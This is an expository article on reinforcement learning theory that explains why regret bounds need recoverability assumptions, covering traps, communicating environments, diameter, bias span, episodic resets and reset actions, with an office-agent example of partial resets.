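# Which recoverability assumptions in reinforcement learning theory can partial engineered resets restore?

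## Why do regret bounds need an assumption about recovery?

Reinforcement learning is the study of how a learner can come to act well in an unknown environment by trial and error. After each action, the environment changes and returns a numerical reward, and the learner tries to collect as much total reward as it can. Theorists have proved many guarantees about how fast such learners improve. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that nearly all of these guarantees assume, explicitly or implicitly, that the learner can recover from any error.

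Engineers try to build recovery into the systems they run. For example, an AI agent that does office work may run inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer whose whole state its operators can save and later restore. If the agent deletes the wrong folder, restoring the machine brings it back. But if the agent has emailed the wrong price list to a customer, restoring the machine clears the message from the agent's outbox while the customer still has it. The reset is partial because it covers only the machine and not the rest of the world. To determine which of the guarantees that the theory derives from full recovery, if any, a partial reset can bring back, we first need to know what those guarantees are and why they fail without recovery.

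### Environments, policies and regret

The standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states and actions, rewards and transition probabilities. At each step the learner observes the current state s and chooses an action a. It then receives a random reward between 0 and 1, with mean r(s, a), and moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). Rewards and transitions depend only on the current state and action, so the state has to contain everything about the past that affects them. For the office agent, that includes the contents of the disk, but also the customer's inbox and what the customer now believes about prices.

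A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The simplest kind, a stationary policy, assigns one action to each state. A learning algorithm is a more general policy that may use the entire history so far and may choose at random. The average reward of a policy from a starting state s is its expected total reward over T steps divided by T, in the limit as T grows. In an MDP with finitely many states and actions, some stationary policy achieves the highest possible average reward, usually written ρ*(s).

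Regret measures what the learner loses through not knowing the environment. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, defines the regret of a policy π in an environment μ over T steps as

R_T(π, μ) = (highest expected total reward of any policy in μ over T steps) − (expected total reward of π in μ over T steps).

Auer, Jaksch and Ortner replace the first term with Tρ* in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*. In the environments they study, where the learner can get from any state to any other, this changes the expected regret by an amount that does not grow with T. Both definitions compare the learner with the best policy run from the start, not with the best that could still be done from the state the learner has reached.

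Since each reward lies between 0 and 1, regret over T steps is at most T. Regret that grows in proportion to T is as bad as possible, up to a constant factor. A guarantee is useful when it shows that regret is sublinear, meaning that R_T / T goes to zero. For instance, a learner with a regret of √T loses 1,000 units of reward over a million steps, an average of 0.001 per step.

Leike calls a class of environments learnable if a single algorithm has a sublinear regret guarantee across the class. Every environment has some policy with zero regret, namely its optimal policy, but a learner does not know which environment it is in, so the same algorithm has to do well in all of them.

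### Traps

A trap is a set of states that the learner cannot leave and in which the best achievable reward is lower than it was before entry. Both conditions are needed, because a region with no exit is harmless if the learner can earn as much reward inside as outside, and if a bad region has an exit, the learner loses only the reward it misses on the way back. Bounds for environments without traps therefore often contain the diameter, which is the longest expected travel time between any two states by the fastest route.

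In a trap, the loss has no such limit. If entering the trap lowers the best achievable average reward by g per step, a learner that enters at step t has lost about g(T − t) by step T. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines a trap as a state that forces regret to grow at least linearly once the learner reaches it. In the paper's formal version, an action enters a trap if, in the limit of no discounting, the most the learner can still earn after it is less than the most it could have earned after the best available action.

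### Two environments and one choice

The standard proof that traps make learning impossible uses two environments. Leike credits it to Marcus Hutter, who calls it the HeavenHell example in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. In environment μ₁, action α leads to "hell", where the reward is 0 at every later step whatever the learner does, and action β leads to "heaven", where the reward is always 1. Environment μ₂ is the same with the two actions swapped. The learner knows all this except whether it is in μ₁ or μ₂.

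After the learner's first choice, nothing it does affects its reward. Any algorithm's performance therefore depends only on the probability p that it picks α at the first step.

| First action | Regret in μ₁ | Regret in μ₂ |
|---|---|---|
| α | T | 0 |
| β | 0 | T |
| α with probability p | pT | (1 − p)T |

(Counting a reward for the first step changes these figures by at most one.) Leike gives the first two rows, and the third follows by averaging them. In the worse of the two environments, the regret is max(p, 1 − p) · T. Since p and 1 − p add up to 1, the larger is at least ½, so the worst-case regret is at least T/2, which a fair coin achieves. The class is therefore not learnable, even though it has only two members.

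Regret is linear on average as well as in the worst case. The two regrets in the last row add up to T for every p, so their average is T/2 for every algorithm. *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* (Osband and Van Roy, 2016) states that if heaven is equally likely to lie behind either action, no algorithm has an expected regret below T/2, even if it knows the entire structure of the problem. Better odds reduce the expected regret, but it remains linear in T. A learner that is rightly 90% confident that β leads to heaven should choose β, and its expected regret is then T/10.

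The argument requires that the learner choose before it has any evidence about which environment it is in, and that it be unable to revisit the choice once the evidence arrives. Without the second condition, the difficulty goes away. Suppose the learner can choose again at every step between the same two actions, and either α always gives reward 0 and β always gives reward 1, or the reverse. It tries α once and, if the reward is 0, switches to β for good. Its regret is at most 1, however large T is, whereas when it could not revisit its choice, the same initial ignorance lost it the reward from half of all steps.

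The problem arises even though the example has only three states and two actions, no noise, no limit on computation, and no adversary that reacts to the learner. Larger and messier environments only add more places where the same choice can occur. Accordingly, *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* treats sublinear regret as provably impossible for general MDPs in which some mistakes are permanent.

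Algorithms with good guarantees in other settings are especially exposed to traps because those guarantees depend on exploration. A learner that never tries an action risks linear regret, since that action might be the best one, so the usual algorithms eventually try every action. Kosoy observes that algorithms designed for sufficiently general classes of environments end up entering every trap they encounter. For example, a learner might pick one of five actions uniformly at random on 5% of its steps. If one of those actions leads into a trap from a state the learner keeps visiting, random exploration alone gives it a 1% chance of entering the trap on each visit. After 500 visits, the chance that it has avoided the trap is below 1%.

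### Could regret be defined more leniently?

The example may seem unfair to the learner, which had no way of knowing which choice was fatal. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* proposes a weaker criterion, which counts the learner's wrong decisions given the history it has actually produced. The fatal first choice then counts as one error. Every action in hell is equally good, so the learner makes no further errors and does well by this criterion despite being in hell.

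Criteria of this kind are much easier to meet. Leike studies Thompson sampling, in which the learner draws one environment at random from its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were the true one, and then draws again. He proves that in any countable class of environments, including those with traps, the expected gap between what the method will earn from here on and what the best policy would earn shrinks to zero. To get sublinear regret from this result, he needs some conditions on how the learner discounts the future and an assumption he calls recoverability. Under this assumption, the value still available after a long stretch of the worst possible behaviour approaches the value available after an equally long stretch of optimal behaviour.

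Regret bounds need an assumption about recovery because learning can improve what a learner does from its current position but cannot change the position it is already in. The assumption ensures that this position matters little in the long run. The learner must still learn how to act well. *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (2008), which deals with environments whose responses may depend on the whole history, notes that recoverability alone is not enough to identify optimal behaviour.

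The lenient criteria measure the wrong thing for someone who has to live with the results. If an agent handles the remaining customers perfectly, that does not make up for the customer the firm lost by sending out the wrong price list, and regret in the strict sense counts that loss.

Plaut and colleagues sort the literature on ways around this impossibility into three groups. The first assumes that every error is recoverable, through connected environments or periodic resets. The second gives the learner enough prior knowledge to avoid disaster, and the third lets it ask for outside help. Kosoy's own algorithm belongs to the third group because it may hand single decisions to an advisor who never enters a trap. Sandboxes and snapshots are attempts to engineer the environment so that the recoverability assumption holds.

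### Staying out of traps and earning well

A learner can avoid traps and still have high regret. Suppose the two environments above have a third action, "wait", which keeps the learner where it is and gives a reward c smaller than 1. A learner that always waits never enters hell, but it loses 1 − c at every step compared with a policy that goes straight to heaven, so its regret is (1 − c)T. Waiting for a while before choosing does not help, because waiting looks the same in both environments and so gives the learner no information about which one it is in. If it waits for τ steps and then picks, its regret averaged over the two environments is (1 − c)τ + (T − τ)/2. This is at least the smaller of T/2 and (1 − c)T, so it is linear in T for every c below 1. Similarly, an office agent whose operators have blocked outgoing mail cannot send a customer the wrong prices, but it also cannot do the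 useful work of sending the right ones.

Kosoy draws the same distinction using an advisor who takes only safe actions and takes the best action with some small probability. A learner that delegates every decision to this advisor stays out of traps but can still have linear regret. Her example is an environment with a single state, where no action can do lasting harm. An advisor who picks actions at random is safe there but earns only the average of the available rewards.

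The two aims also call for different standards of success. A learner that errs on one step in a thousand, losing one unit of reward each time, loses 1,000 units over T = 1,000,000 steps. That is √T regret, which theorists consider a good result. If each error were fatal, the learner would last about 1,000 steps on average and would have practically no chance of reaching the end. This is why Plaut and colleagues, when they treat catastrophe on its own, require the total excess risk to go to zero as T grows, whereas for reward they require only that the average loss per step does. They also prove that, in their setting with a human mentor, an algorithm that meets the stricter requirement in every environment of the class has sublinear regret relative to the mentor. They add that this result applies to guarantees across the class, and that in any particular MDP, avoiding catastrophe is generally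 not enough for high reward.

Sublinear regret limits a learner's chance of entering a trap early in a run, but not near the end. Suppose the best policy avoids a trap that reduces reward by g per step. A learner that has entered the trap by step T/2 with probability q has expected regret of at least about qgT/2, so q must approach zero as T grows if regret is sublinear. But a learner can enter the trap during the last √T steps and add at most √T to its regret, which a sublinear bound can allow. Operators who mean to keep the learner running after step T therefore need a separate guarantee against traps.

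## How do communicating environments, bounded diameter and episodic resets each rule out traps?

A learner's regret guarantee has to rest on an assumption about how the environment's states connect, unless the learner knows the dangers in advance or can ask for help. Rosenberg and Mansour (2020) make this point about MDPs in general in *Oracle-Efficient Regret Minimization in Factored MDPs with Unknown Structure*. Bartlett and Tewari (2009) explain in *REGAL* that the learner may be in a state from which it cannot reach the best rewards, as in the heaven and hell example. The assumptions differ in how much they rule out, which regret bounds they support, and who or what has to make them true.

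### Communicating environments and the diameter

An MDP is communicating if, for every pair of states s and s′, some policy leads from s to s′. Auer and colleagues define the diameter, the longest expected trip by the fastest route, as

D = max over s ≠ s′ of ( min over π of E[T(s′ | π, s)] ),

where T(s′ | π, s) is the number of steps that policy π takes to reach s′ for the first time from s. For example, if the only exit from some state opens with probability 0.01 per step, leaving takes 100 steps on average and D is at least 100. An MDP with finitely many states is communicating exactly when D is finite.

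A communicating MDP has no traps because a learner in a bad state s can always travel to a good state s′ and act optimally from there. The trip takes at most D steps on average and loses at most one unit of reward per step. The best total reward from s is therefore at most D lower than from s′, however long the run. Averaged over T steps, the difference is at most D/T, which approaches zero as T grows, so the best average reward ρ* is the same from every state.

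The assumption requires only that a way back exists, and the learner still has to find it. Some older work makes the stronger assumption that the MDP is ergodic, meaning that every policy eventually visits every state. In an ergodic environment, even a learner that acts badly eventually leaves bad states.

Auer and colleagues prove their bound for an algorithm called UCRL2, which knows the number of states S and the number of actions A but not D. It works in phases. At the start of each phase, it estimates the rewards and transition probabilities from its experience so far and forms the set of all MDPs that are statistically compatible with that experience. From this set it picks the MDP that allows the highest average reward, and it follows the best policy for that MDP. The phase ends when the algorithm has doubled the number of times it has tried some action in some state. If the optimistic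 model is right, the learner earns close to the maximum, and if it is wrong, the learner collects data exactly where the model is mistaken. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret satisfies

R_T ≤ 34 · D · S · √(A · T · log(T/δ))

for every starting state and every T > 1.

The diameter enters the proof at one step. Let ρ̃ be the best average reward in the optimistic model, and let h̃(s) be the relative value of state s in that model, meaning the extra total reward the learner can expect from starting in s rather than in some reference state. If the optimistic policy takes action a in state s, then

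ρ̃ + h̃(s) = r̃(s, a) + Σ p̃(s′ | s, a) h̃(s′),

where the tildes mark the model's rewards and probabilities and the sum runs over all next states s′. Because ρ̃ is at least about as large as ρ*, the learner's loss in one step is at most about ρ̃ minus the reward it receives. Setting aside errors about rewards, this equals

Σ [p̃(s′ | s, a) − p(s′ | s, a)] h̃(s′) + [Σ p(s′ | s, a) h̃(s′) − h̃(s)].

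The last bracket is the expected change in h̃ from one step to the next, and these changes largely cancel over a run. The error in the transition probabilities remains, and it adds at most its size times the range of h̃ to the regret. Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2018) recount in *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* that this range is at most D in a communicating MDP. With high probability, the true MDP is among the compatible ones, so the optimistic planner can always use the true route from a low-valued state to a high-valued one. If there were no way back from some state, D would be infinite, and the proof could not bound the regret from even a tiny error in a transition probability.

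After n tries of an action in a state, the error in its estimated transition probabilities is about √(S/n), ignoring constants and logarithms. Over all T tries, spread across the SA state-action pairs, these errors add up to at most about √S · √(SAT). Multiplying by D gives the order of the bound, DS√(AT).

In an environment with 20 states and 4 actions, S√(AT) is 400,000 for a run of 100 million steps. With D = 10, the bound is of order 4 million, or 0.04 per step. With D = 1,000, it is of order 400 million, or 4 per step, which is uninformative because a learner cannot lose more than 1 per step. These figures omit the constant 34 and the logarithm. With both included and δ = 0.05, the bound for D = 10 falls below 1 per step only after about 5 billion steps. The bound per step is proportional to D/√T, so a diameter ten times as large requires a run about a hundred times as long to reach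 the same bound per step.

Some dependence of regret on D is unavoidable. For any algorithm, any S and A of at least 10, and large enough D and T, Auer and colleagues construct an MDP in which the expected regret is at least 0.015√(DSAT). This lower bound grows with the square root of D, while the upper bound grows linearly with D, so an uninformative upper bound does not show that learning fails.

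A finite diameter also offers little protection if it is longer than the run. The following calculation has no published source. Suppose the heaven and hell example has exits that lead back to the first choice. The learner can leave heaven at any step, but the exit from hell opens with probability 1/D per step. The environment is now communicating, with a diameter of about D. Suppose the learner runs for T = D/10 steps. In the worse of the two environments, it first picks the wrong action with probability at least ½, and it then has at most a 10% chance of getting out before the run ends. Its expected regret is therefore at least 0.45T, almost as much as with a real trap.

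However, a huge diameter can be harmless. Anselmi, Gaujal and Rebuffi (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning in a Birth and Death Process*, study a processor that serves a queue of jobs that disappear if they wait too long. A full queue is so rare that the diameter grows at least as fast as S to the power S − 2, where S is the number of states. For 20 states, that is about 10²³. Yet they prove that a slightly modified UCRL2 has regret of order √(E₂AT), up to logarithms, where E₂ stays bounded as S grows. States that the system rarely visits contribute little to the average reward, so the learner does not need to know them well. This result depends on the queue's special structure.

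Requiring an MDP to be communicating is much stronger than requiring it to have no traps. If the state of the office agent's environment records which customers have read which messages, no policy can return a customer who has read a message to the state of never having seen it. The MDP is then not communicating, even if the message was a harmless greeting. A modeller can leave the greeting out of the state only if it affects no later reward or transition.

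### States that the learner leaves behind

Some environments contain states that a learner passes through once and never sees again, such as the steps of installing an office agent on a new machine. An MDP is weakly communicating if its states split into a set where every state can be reached from every other under some policy, and a possibly empty set of states that are transient under all policies, meaning that the learner eventually leaves them for good. The best average reward is still the same from every state, but the diameter D is infinite in the office example because no policy leads back to the installation steps.

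This relaxation covers only one-way steps that the learner has to take, not optional ones. Suppose the agent can either send a message that cannot be recalled or hold it back forever. The state before sending is not transient under the policy of holding back, and the agent cannot return to it after sending. The MDP is therefore not weakly communicating, even if the message is harmless.

With D infinite, the theory needs another measure of how much a bad position can cost. Bartlett and Tewari use the bias h*, the true environment's counterpart of h̃. It solves

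ρ* + h*(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) h*(s′) ],

and the difference h*(s) − h*(s′) is the total reward that the learner gains, over an unlimited run, by starting in s rather than s′. The bias span, written sp(h*), is the largest value of h* minus the smallest.

Bartlett and Tewari prove that the span is never larger than the diameter, and it can be much smaller. In their example, one state gives a reward of 1 − α per step and another gives 1, and the fastest way from the worse state to the better one succeeds with probability ε per step. The span is then α/ε. With α = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, leaving the worse state takes 100 steps on average but loses only 10 units of reward. The diameter is infinite because there is no way back from the better state. The span measures the reward lost during recovery, whereas the diameter measures recovery time and also counts unnecessary trips.

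A bounded bias span does not rule out traps by itself. Fruit and colleagues describe an environment with two states, with rewards 0 and 1, in which the learner switches states with probability θ per step. The span is 1/(2θ), which grows without limit as θ approaches zero. At θ = 0 the span drops to 0, although a learner that starts in the unrewarding state stays there forever. The bias measures only temporary differences in reward, and this difference is now permanent, so it appears in the average reward instead. A bounded span is therefore useful only together with an assumption, such as weak communication, that makes the best average reward the same from every state.

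### Regret bounds in weakly communicating environments

UCRL2 has linear regret when D is infinite, because it assigns the maximum reward to states it has never visited and keeps trying to reach them, even if no route exists. Bartlett and Tewari's algorithm REGAL limits this optimism by choosing the compatible MDP that maximizes ρ* − C · sp(h*), where C is a positive weight. This penalizes models in which some state is enormously valuable. They prove a regret bound of order sp(h*) · S√(AT), up to logarithms, but the right choice of C depends on how often the learner will visit each state in the coming phase, which cannot be known in advance. A second version, REGAL.C, avoids this problem when given an upper bound on the span, which then replaces sp(h*) in the regret bound.

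A third version, REGAL.D, was meant to work without this knowledge. It guesses that a phase will last at most 2^j steps and doubles the guess whenever the phase turns out longer. Fruit and colleagues found a flaw in the proof of its bound. The proof requires an upper bound on an expression containing −Cℓ, where ℓ is the actual length of the phase, and it replaces ℓ with the guess 2^j. Since ℓ is at most 2^j, −Cℓ is at least −C · 2^j, so the replacement gives a lower bound instead. They tried to repair the proof but failed.

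Their own algorithm, TUCRL, needs no bound on the span. It keeps track of the actions it has tried often without ever arriving in a new state, and it provisionally assumes that those actions cannot lead to one. The threshold is about √(t/(SA)) tries after t steps, which for 20 states and 4 actions is about 1,100 tries after 100 million steps. Because the threshold rises over time, the algorithm occasionally reconsiders routes it had dismissed. Up to logarithms, its regret is of order

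D_C · √(Γ · S_C · A · T) + D_C² · S³ · A,

where S_C and D_C are the number of states and the diameter of the communicating part, and Γ is the largest number of different states to which a single action there can lead. The part after the plus sign covers an initial period in which regret may be linear. For S = 20, A = 4 and D_C = 10, it is 3.2 million before logarithms. Fruit and colleagues also ran the algorithm on a standard taxi-driving task in which 100 of the 500 states are unreachable. The regret of UCRL grew linearly, while TUCRL learned the task.

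The bound requires the learner to start in the communicating part. Fruit and colleagues note that tasks that restart from a fixed distribution meet this condition. They also extend the result to environments with several regions closed off from one another, provided the learner can return to its starting state from every state it can reach. The environment may then contain traps, but only in states the learner cannot reach. The heaven and hell example fails this condition because the learner can reach hell and cannot return.

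Not knowing which states are reachable can itself cause high regret. In a communicating MDP, the regret of UCRL2 eventually grows only in proportion to log T. Fruit and colleagues prove that no algorithm can achieve this with an infinite diameter unless it first has linear regret for an exponentially long time. Their proof uses environments in which some action leads to a better state with an unknown probability ε, so the diameter is 1/ε. If an algorithm has logarithmic regret when ε is zero, then for some small positive ε it has linear regret for a time exponential in a power of the diameter. Each attempt to reach the better state loses some reward, so an algorithm whose regret is about log T when that state is unreachable can make only about log T attempts. If one attempt in D succeeds, the algorithm needs about D attempts, and it will not have made that many until T is around e^D. For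 D = 20, that is almost 500 million steps.

More recent work has improved the bounds and kept the assumption. Boone and Zhang (2024), in *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs*, give the first algorithm with feasible running time whose regret is of order √(sp(h*)SAT), up to logarithms, in every weakly communicating MDP without prior knowledge of the span. No algorithm can have a better order in the worst case. It does this by estimating from the data how much the states differ in bias and using these estimates to limit its optimism. However, if the span is at most c, the full bound has an additional term of order c · S^(5/2) · A^(3/2) · T^(9/20). For c = 10, 20 states and 4 actions, ignoring constants and logarithms, this term exceeds the main one until T is around 10⁷⁴. The algorithm may do far better than its bound, but the bound gives no assurance for runs of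 realistic length.

Boone (2025), in *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes*, determines how fast regret must grow in a fixed environment M as T goes to infinity. His algorithm has expected regret K(M) log T plus terms that grow more slowly, where K(M) is the smallest constant that any consistently good algorithm can achieve. The constant reflects the least regret needed to collect enough evidence against every alternative environment in which a different policy would be best. Boone stresses that the learner runs forever and that "there is no reset mechanism whatsoever"; he assumes a finite diameter instead.

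### Restarting the environment every H steps

In the episodic setting, the environment returns to a fixed starting distribution after every H steps, whatever the learner did. A run of T steps consists of K = T/H episodes. If V* is the highest expected total reward in one episode and V(π_k) is the expected reward of the policy used in episode k, the regret is

R_T = [V* − V(π₁)] + [V* − V(π₂)] + … + [V* − V(π_K)].

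Episodic resets require no assumption about the transitions within an episode, which may include traps. The proof for UCRL2 carries over with H in place of D. At most H steps remain in an episode, so the reward still available can't differ by more than H between two states, and the same counting as before gives a bound of order HS√(AT), up to logarithms. In the example with 20 states, 4 actions and 100 million steps, this is 0.04 per step for H = 10 and 0.4 for H = 100. The horizon also replaces the diameter in environments with too many states to list, as Anselmi and colleagues point out for environments that depend linearly on d unknown parameters. They cite a bound of order √(d³H³T) for that case.

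The reset limits the loss from a trap to the rest of the episode. If episodes last 100 steps, a learner that falls into traps 50 times loses at most 5,000 steps of reward. In a single run of a million steps without resets, a learner that falls into a trap at step 1,000 loses the reward from the remaining 999,000 steps. In the heaven and hell example with resets, the learner tries α in the first episode and, if it ends up in hell, chooses β in every later one. Its regret is at most H, compared with at least T/2 in the worse environment without resets.

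If we treat the whole sequence of episodes as a single run and include the step number within the episode in the state, the learner returns to the starting distribution within H steps from any state. Until then it earns between 0 and 1 per step, and afterwards its position no longer depends on where it was. Two states can therefore differ in bias by at most H, so the bias span is at most H. (This short derivation has no published source.) The diameter can still be far larger than H, because some states may come up only once in a million episodes. Resets therefore limit the reward lost by being in a bad state without making every state easy to reach.

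All of this depends on the reset restoring everything that affects later rewards and transitions. If something carries over between episodes, regret doesn't measure the damage, because the comparison policy also restarts each episode from the same damaged state. Suppose the office agent's episode is one working day. Honest selling earns 60 units a day and pushy selling earns 70, but each day of pushy selling annoys customers and lowers the earnings of every later day by 1, however the agent sells on those days. Pushy selling still earns 10 more than honest selling on any given day, so an agent that is always pushy has zero regret in every episode when compared with the best policy for that day.

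Over 50 days, however, the pushy agent earns 70 + 69 + … + 21 = 2,275 units, while an honest agent would have earned 3,000. The 725-unit difference is policy regret, which compares the agent's earnings with what a fixed alternative would have earned if the agent had followed it from the start, with the customers reacting to it. The episodic theorems remain valid, but they assume that each day begins from the same distribution, and here the days get steadily worse. The usual regret calculation does not detect this failed assumption because the daily benchmark declines along with the agent's earnings.

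### Recoverability when the whole history matters

The assumptions about states are hard to apply if the environment's response can depend on everything that has happened so far, since the learner may then never be in the same situation twice. Leike therefore defines recoverability in terms of value. Let V*(x_t) be the highest expected discounted reward, per unit of discount weight, that is still available after the history x_t before step t. An environment is recoverable if

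sup over π of | E*[V*(x_t)] − E^π[V*(x_t)] | → 0 as t → ∞,

where E* averages over the histories that the optimal policy produces and E^π over those of policy π. So even the worst early behaviour must eventually cost almost none of the value still available. In the heaven and hell example, the difference stays at 1 for every t.

Leike's theorem applies to policies that are asymptotically optimal in mean, which means that the expected gap to the best policy from the learner's current position goes to zero. He proves that Thompson sampling has this property. Such a policy has sublinear regret in a recoverable environment if the discount weights are positive and never increase, and if the effective horizon grows more slowly than the time step t. The effective horizon is the number of future steps that carry all but a small fraction of the remaining discount weight.

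In the proof, recoverability makes the best available value nearly the same after the learner's history as after the comparison policy's. The conditions on discounting let Leike convert differences in discounted value into differences in total reward. If the effective horizon grew in proportion to t, the learner could keep spending a fixed share of its time exploring, and regret could be linear. Unlike the bounds of order √T, the theorem gives no rate, so it does not show how long a learner must run before its average loss is small.

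Whether an environment counts as recoverable also depends on how far ahead the learner looks. Leike states that every weakly communicating environment with finitely many states is recoverable if the effective horizon grows without limit, even if the learner observes only part of the state, as in a partially observable MDP (POMDP). Geometric discounting does not meet this condition because its horizon stays fixed. With a discount factor of 0.99, the next 459 steps always carry 99% of the weight. If repairing a customer relationship takes 1,000 steps, the learner gives the benefit almost no weight, however late in the run it is. Leike suggests weights proportional to e^(−√t)/√t instead. The horizon is then about 940 steps at step 10,000 and about 92,000 steps at step 100 million. By that point, the 1,000 steps spent on a repair hardly matter.

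Of these assumptions, an operator can satisfy only the episodic reset by restarting the environment. The others are mostly facts about the world, although the designer can choose the starting state and the discounting. The table omits constants and logarithms.

| Assumption | What it forbids | Regret bound | Who or what must make it true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communicating, with finite diameter D | Any state without a way to every other state, even a harmless one | DS√(AT) for UCRL2; at least √(DSAT) in the worst case (Auer and colleagues) | The world must offer a route between any two states that takes at most D steps on average |
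| Weakly communicating, with bias span at most c | Optional steps with no way back | cS√(AT) if the learner knows c (Bartlett and Tewari); √(cSAT) for extremely large T (Boone and Zhang) | The world must allow recovery at a cost of at most c units of reward |
| Start in a communicating part with diameter D_C | Reachable states that do not lead back to the start; traps may exist elsewhere | D_C√(ΓS_C AT) plus a start-up cost (Fruit and colleagues) | The world must keep traps out of reach, and the designer must choose a suitable starting state |
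| Episodic reset every H steps | Any effect on later rewards or transitions that outlasts an episode | HS√(AT) | The operator must restore everything that affects later rewards and transitions |
| Recoverability | Early mistakes that permanently lower the value still available | Sublinear, with no rate (Leike) | The world must allow recovery, and the designer must choose a discounting scheme under which its cost fades |

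## What does a complete reset restore, and what does it leave open?

An operator who can restart the environment every H steps can usually also restart it on request. Theorists model this with an extra action, RESET, which leads from every state to a fixed starting state s₀ with probability 1. *Improved Sample Complexity for Incremental Autonomous Exploration in MDPs* (Tarbouriech, Valko and colleagues, 2020) assumes such an action because a learner in an arbitrary environment may otherwise get stuck and never return to s₀.

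Dai (2023), in *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes*, notes that environments with a reset action are communicating, so UCRL2's guarantee applies to them. The following proof and its diameter bound have no published source.

In an MDP with finitely many states, let S₀ be the set of states the learner can reach from s₀ with positive probability under some policy. No action leads out of S₀, because any state reachable from a state in S₀ is also reachable from s₀. Let L(s) be the minimum expected time to reach s from s₀ over all policies, including those that use RESET.

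L(s) is finite for every s in S₀. Because s is reachable, some sequence of n actions takes the learner from s₀ to s along a particular path with probability p > 0. The learner tries these actions in order and resets as soon as it leaves the path. Each attempt takes at most n + 1 steps, including the reset, and the learner needs 1/p attempts on average, so L(s) is at most (n + 1)/p.

To get from any state s in S₀ to another state s′, the learner can reset and then take the fastest route from s₀. This takes 1 + L(s′) steps on average. S₀ is therefore a communicating MDP, and its diameter satisfies

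D ≤ 1 + max over s in S₀ of L(s).

In the heaven and hell example, both places are one step from the start, so a reset action reduces the diameter from infinity to 2. If a reset takes c steps on average instead of one, c replaces the 1 in the bound.

The learner may not know which states belong to S₀, but TUCRL does not require this knowledge. Fruit and colleagues note that resets satisfy TUCRL's condition on the starting state. With a reset action, the communicating part is S₀, so the bound above limits the diameter that appears in TUCRL's regret guarantee.

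A known policy can sometimes replace a reset. Roger, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Mixing Regularization for Average-Reward Q-Learning and Q-Planning*, assume a policy under which the influence of the starting state fades. After m steps from any state, the policy has at least a probability β of having landed in a state drawn from one fixed distribution, which covers all states. With m = 10 and β = 0.1, reaching such a state takes at most 100 steps on average. But such a policy can exist only in an environment that is already communicating, whereas a reset action adds exits that the environment lacks.

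### How long can the shortest route be?

A finite diameter can be too large to be of use. Suppose a goal lies at the end of a chain of 20 steps. Each step succeeds with probability ½, and a failure returns the learner to the start. Let E_k be the expected time to reach position k. To reach position k + 1, the learner must first reach k and then try one more step, after which it has to start over with probability ½:

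E_(k+1) = E_k + 1 + ½ E_(k+1), so E_(k+1) = 2E_k + 2 and E_k = 2^(k+1) − 2.

For k = 20, this is 2,097,150 steps, even for a learner that knows the chain perfectly. With 21 states and two actions, UCRL2's bound DS√(AT) falls below one unit of reward per step only after about 4 × 10¹⁵ steps, ignoring the constant and logarithm.

Learning can also take very long even when the shortest routes are short. Tarbouriech and colleagues cite Lim and Auer's result that finding every state within L expected steps of s₀ may take a learner with a reset action a number of steps exponential in L or in the number of those states. This happens when the route to a state runs through others that the learner cannot reach at will. For example, suppose the first action leads at random to one of 1,000 rooms, and in each room a different action opens the door to the same hall. Someone who knows the right action for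 every room can reach the hall in two steps, but a learner has to find each room's action separately and can't choose which room it enters.

Tarbouriech and colleagues' algorithm, DisCo, therefore searches only for states it can reach through states it has already learned to reach. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it needs on the order of L⁵ΓSA/ε² steps, where S is the number of such states, Γ is the largest number of states one action can lead to, and ε is the permitted error in travel time. For L = 10, S = 50, Γ = 5, A = 4 and ε = 1, this expression comes to 100 million steps.

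### Five properties of the reset in the theory

The assumption that RESET leads to s₀ from every state includes more than the ability to return. It combines the following properties, and papers rarely state all of them.

1. The reset restores everything that affects later rewards and transitions, not only the office agent's disk.
2. It comes whatever the agent did. An operator who restores the machine only when something looks wrong will not restore it after damage that nobody has noticed.
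3. The agent cannot disable it. An office agent that can delete its own backups may reach a state from which nobody can restore the machine.
4. It is free. In the episodic setting, a reset takes no time and costs no reward, and as an action it takes a single step.
5. It spares the learner's memory. The environment goes back to the start, but the learner keeps what it has found out.

A single reachable state in which RESET fails is enough to break the proof above, because that state may have no exit.

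A reset that takes time or effort keeps the diameter finite but limits how many trials a learner can run. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that typical algorithms run thousands or millions of trials and implicitly require a reset for each. In robotics, according to *Leave no Trace* (2017), a hard-coded routine or a person has to perform each reset. If a person takes two minutes to put everything back, 100,000 trials require 139 days of continuous resetting.

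Some papers therefore include the cost of resets in the model. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Autonomous Exploration and Multi-Goal Stochastic Shortest Path* (2022) assigns a fixed cost to every use of RESET. *Provable Reset-free Reinforcement Learning by No-Regret Reduction* (2023) counts resets and assumes that every episode begins in a state from which some policy needs none. If this is assumed only for the first episode, then for every algorithm there is an environment in which the number of resets grows linearly.

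With free resets, a learner can also learn the wrong policy. Suppose s₀ gives a reward of 1 and then leads to a state with reward 0 and no exit. Without resets, the best average reward is 0. With a reset action that gives no reward, the learner can alternate between collecting 1 and resetting, for an average of ½. A learner with sublinear regret will learn to reset on every second step, and this policy is worthless without resets. Dai excludes such cases by assuming that the reset action does not raise the best average reward attainable from s₀. The best policy then needs no resets, and Dai evaluates learners by both their regret and the number of resets they use.

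### The learner's memory

In the theory, the learner is not part of the MDP, so resetting the environment cannot change the learner. But an office agent may store everything it has learned on the disk of the machine that the operator restores. The following argument, which has no published source, shows what happens if the reset includes this memory.

The full state is a pair (x, m), where x is the state of the environment and m is the learner's memory. A complete reset returns this pair to (x₀, m₀), so the learner never improves and, apart from chance, acts in every episode as it did in the first. If its expected loss in the first episode is Δ compared with the best policy, its expected regret after K episodes is KΔ.

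In the heaven and hell example with episodes of H steps, a learner whose memory is erased at each reset chooses α with the same probability in every episode. In the worse of the two environments, it loses at least H/2 per episode on average. Over K episodes, this adds up to at least KH/2 = T/2, the same lower bound as without any resets. A learner that keeps its memory loses at most H in total.

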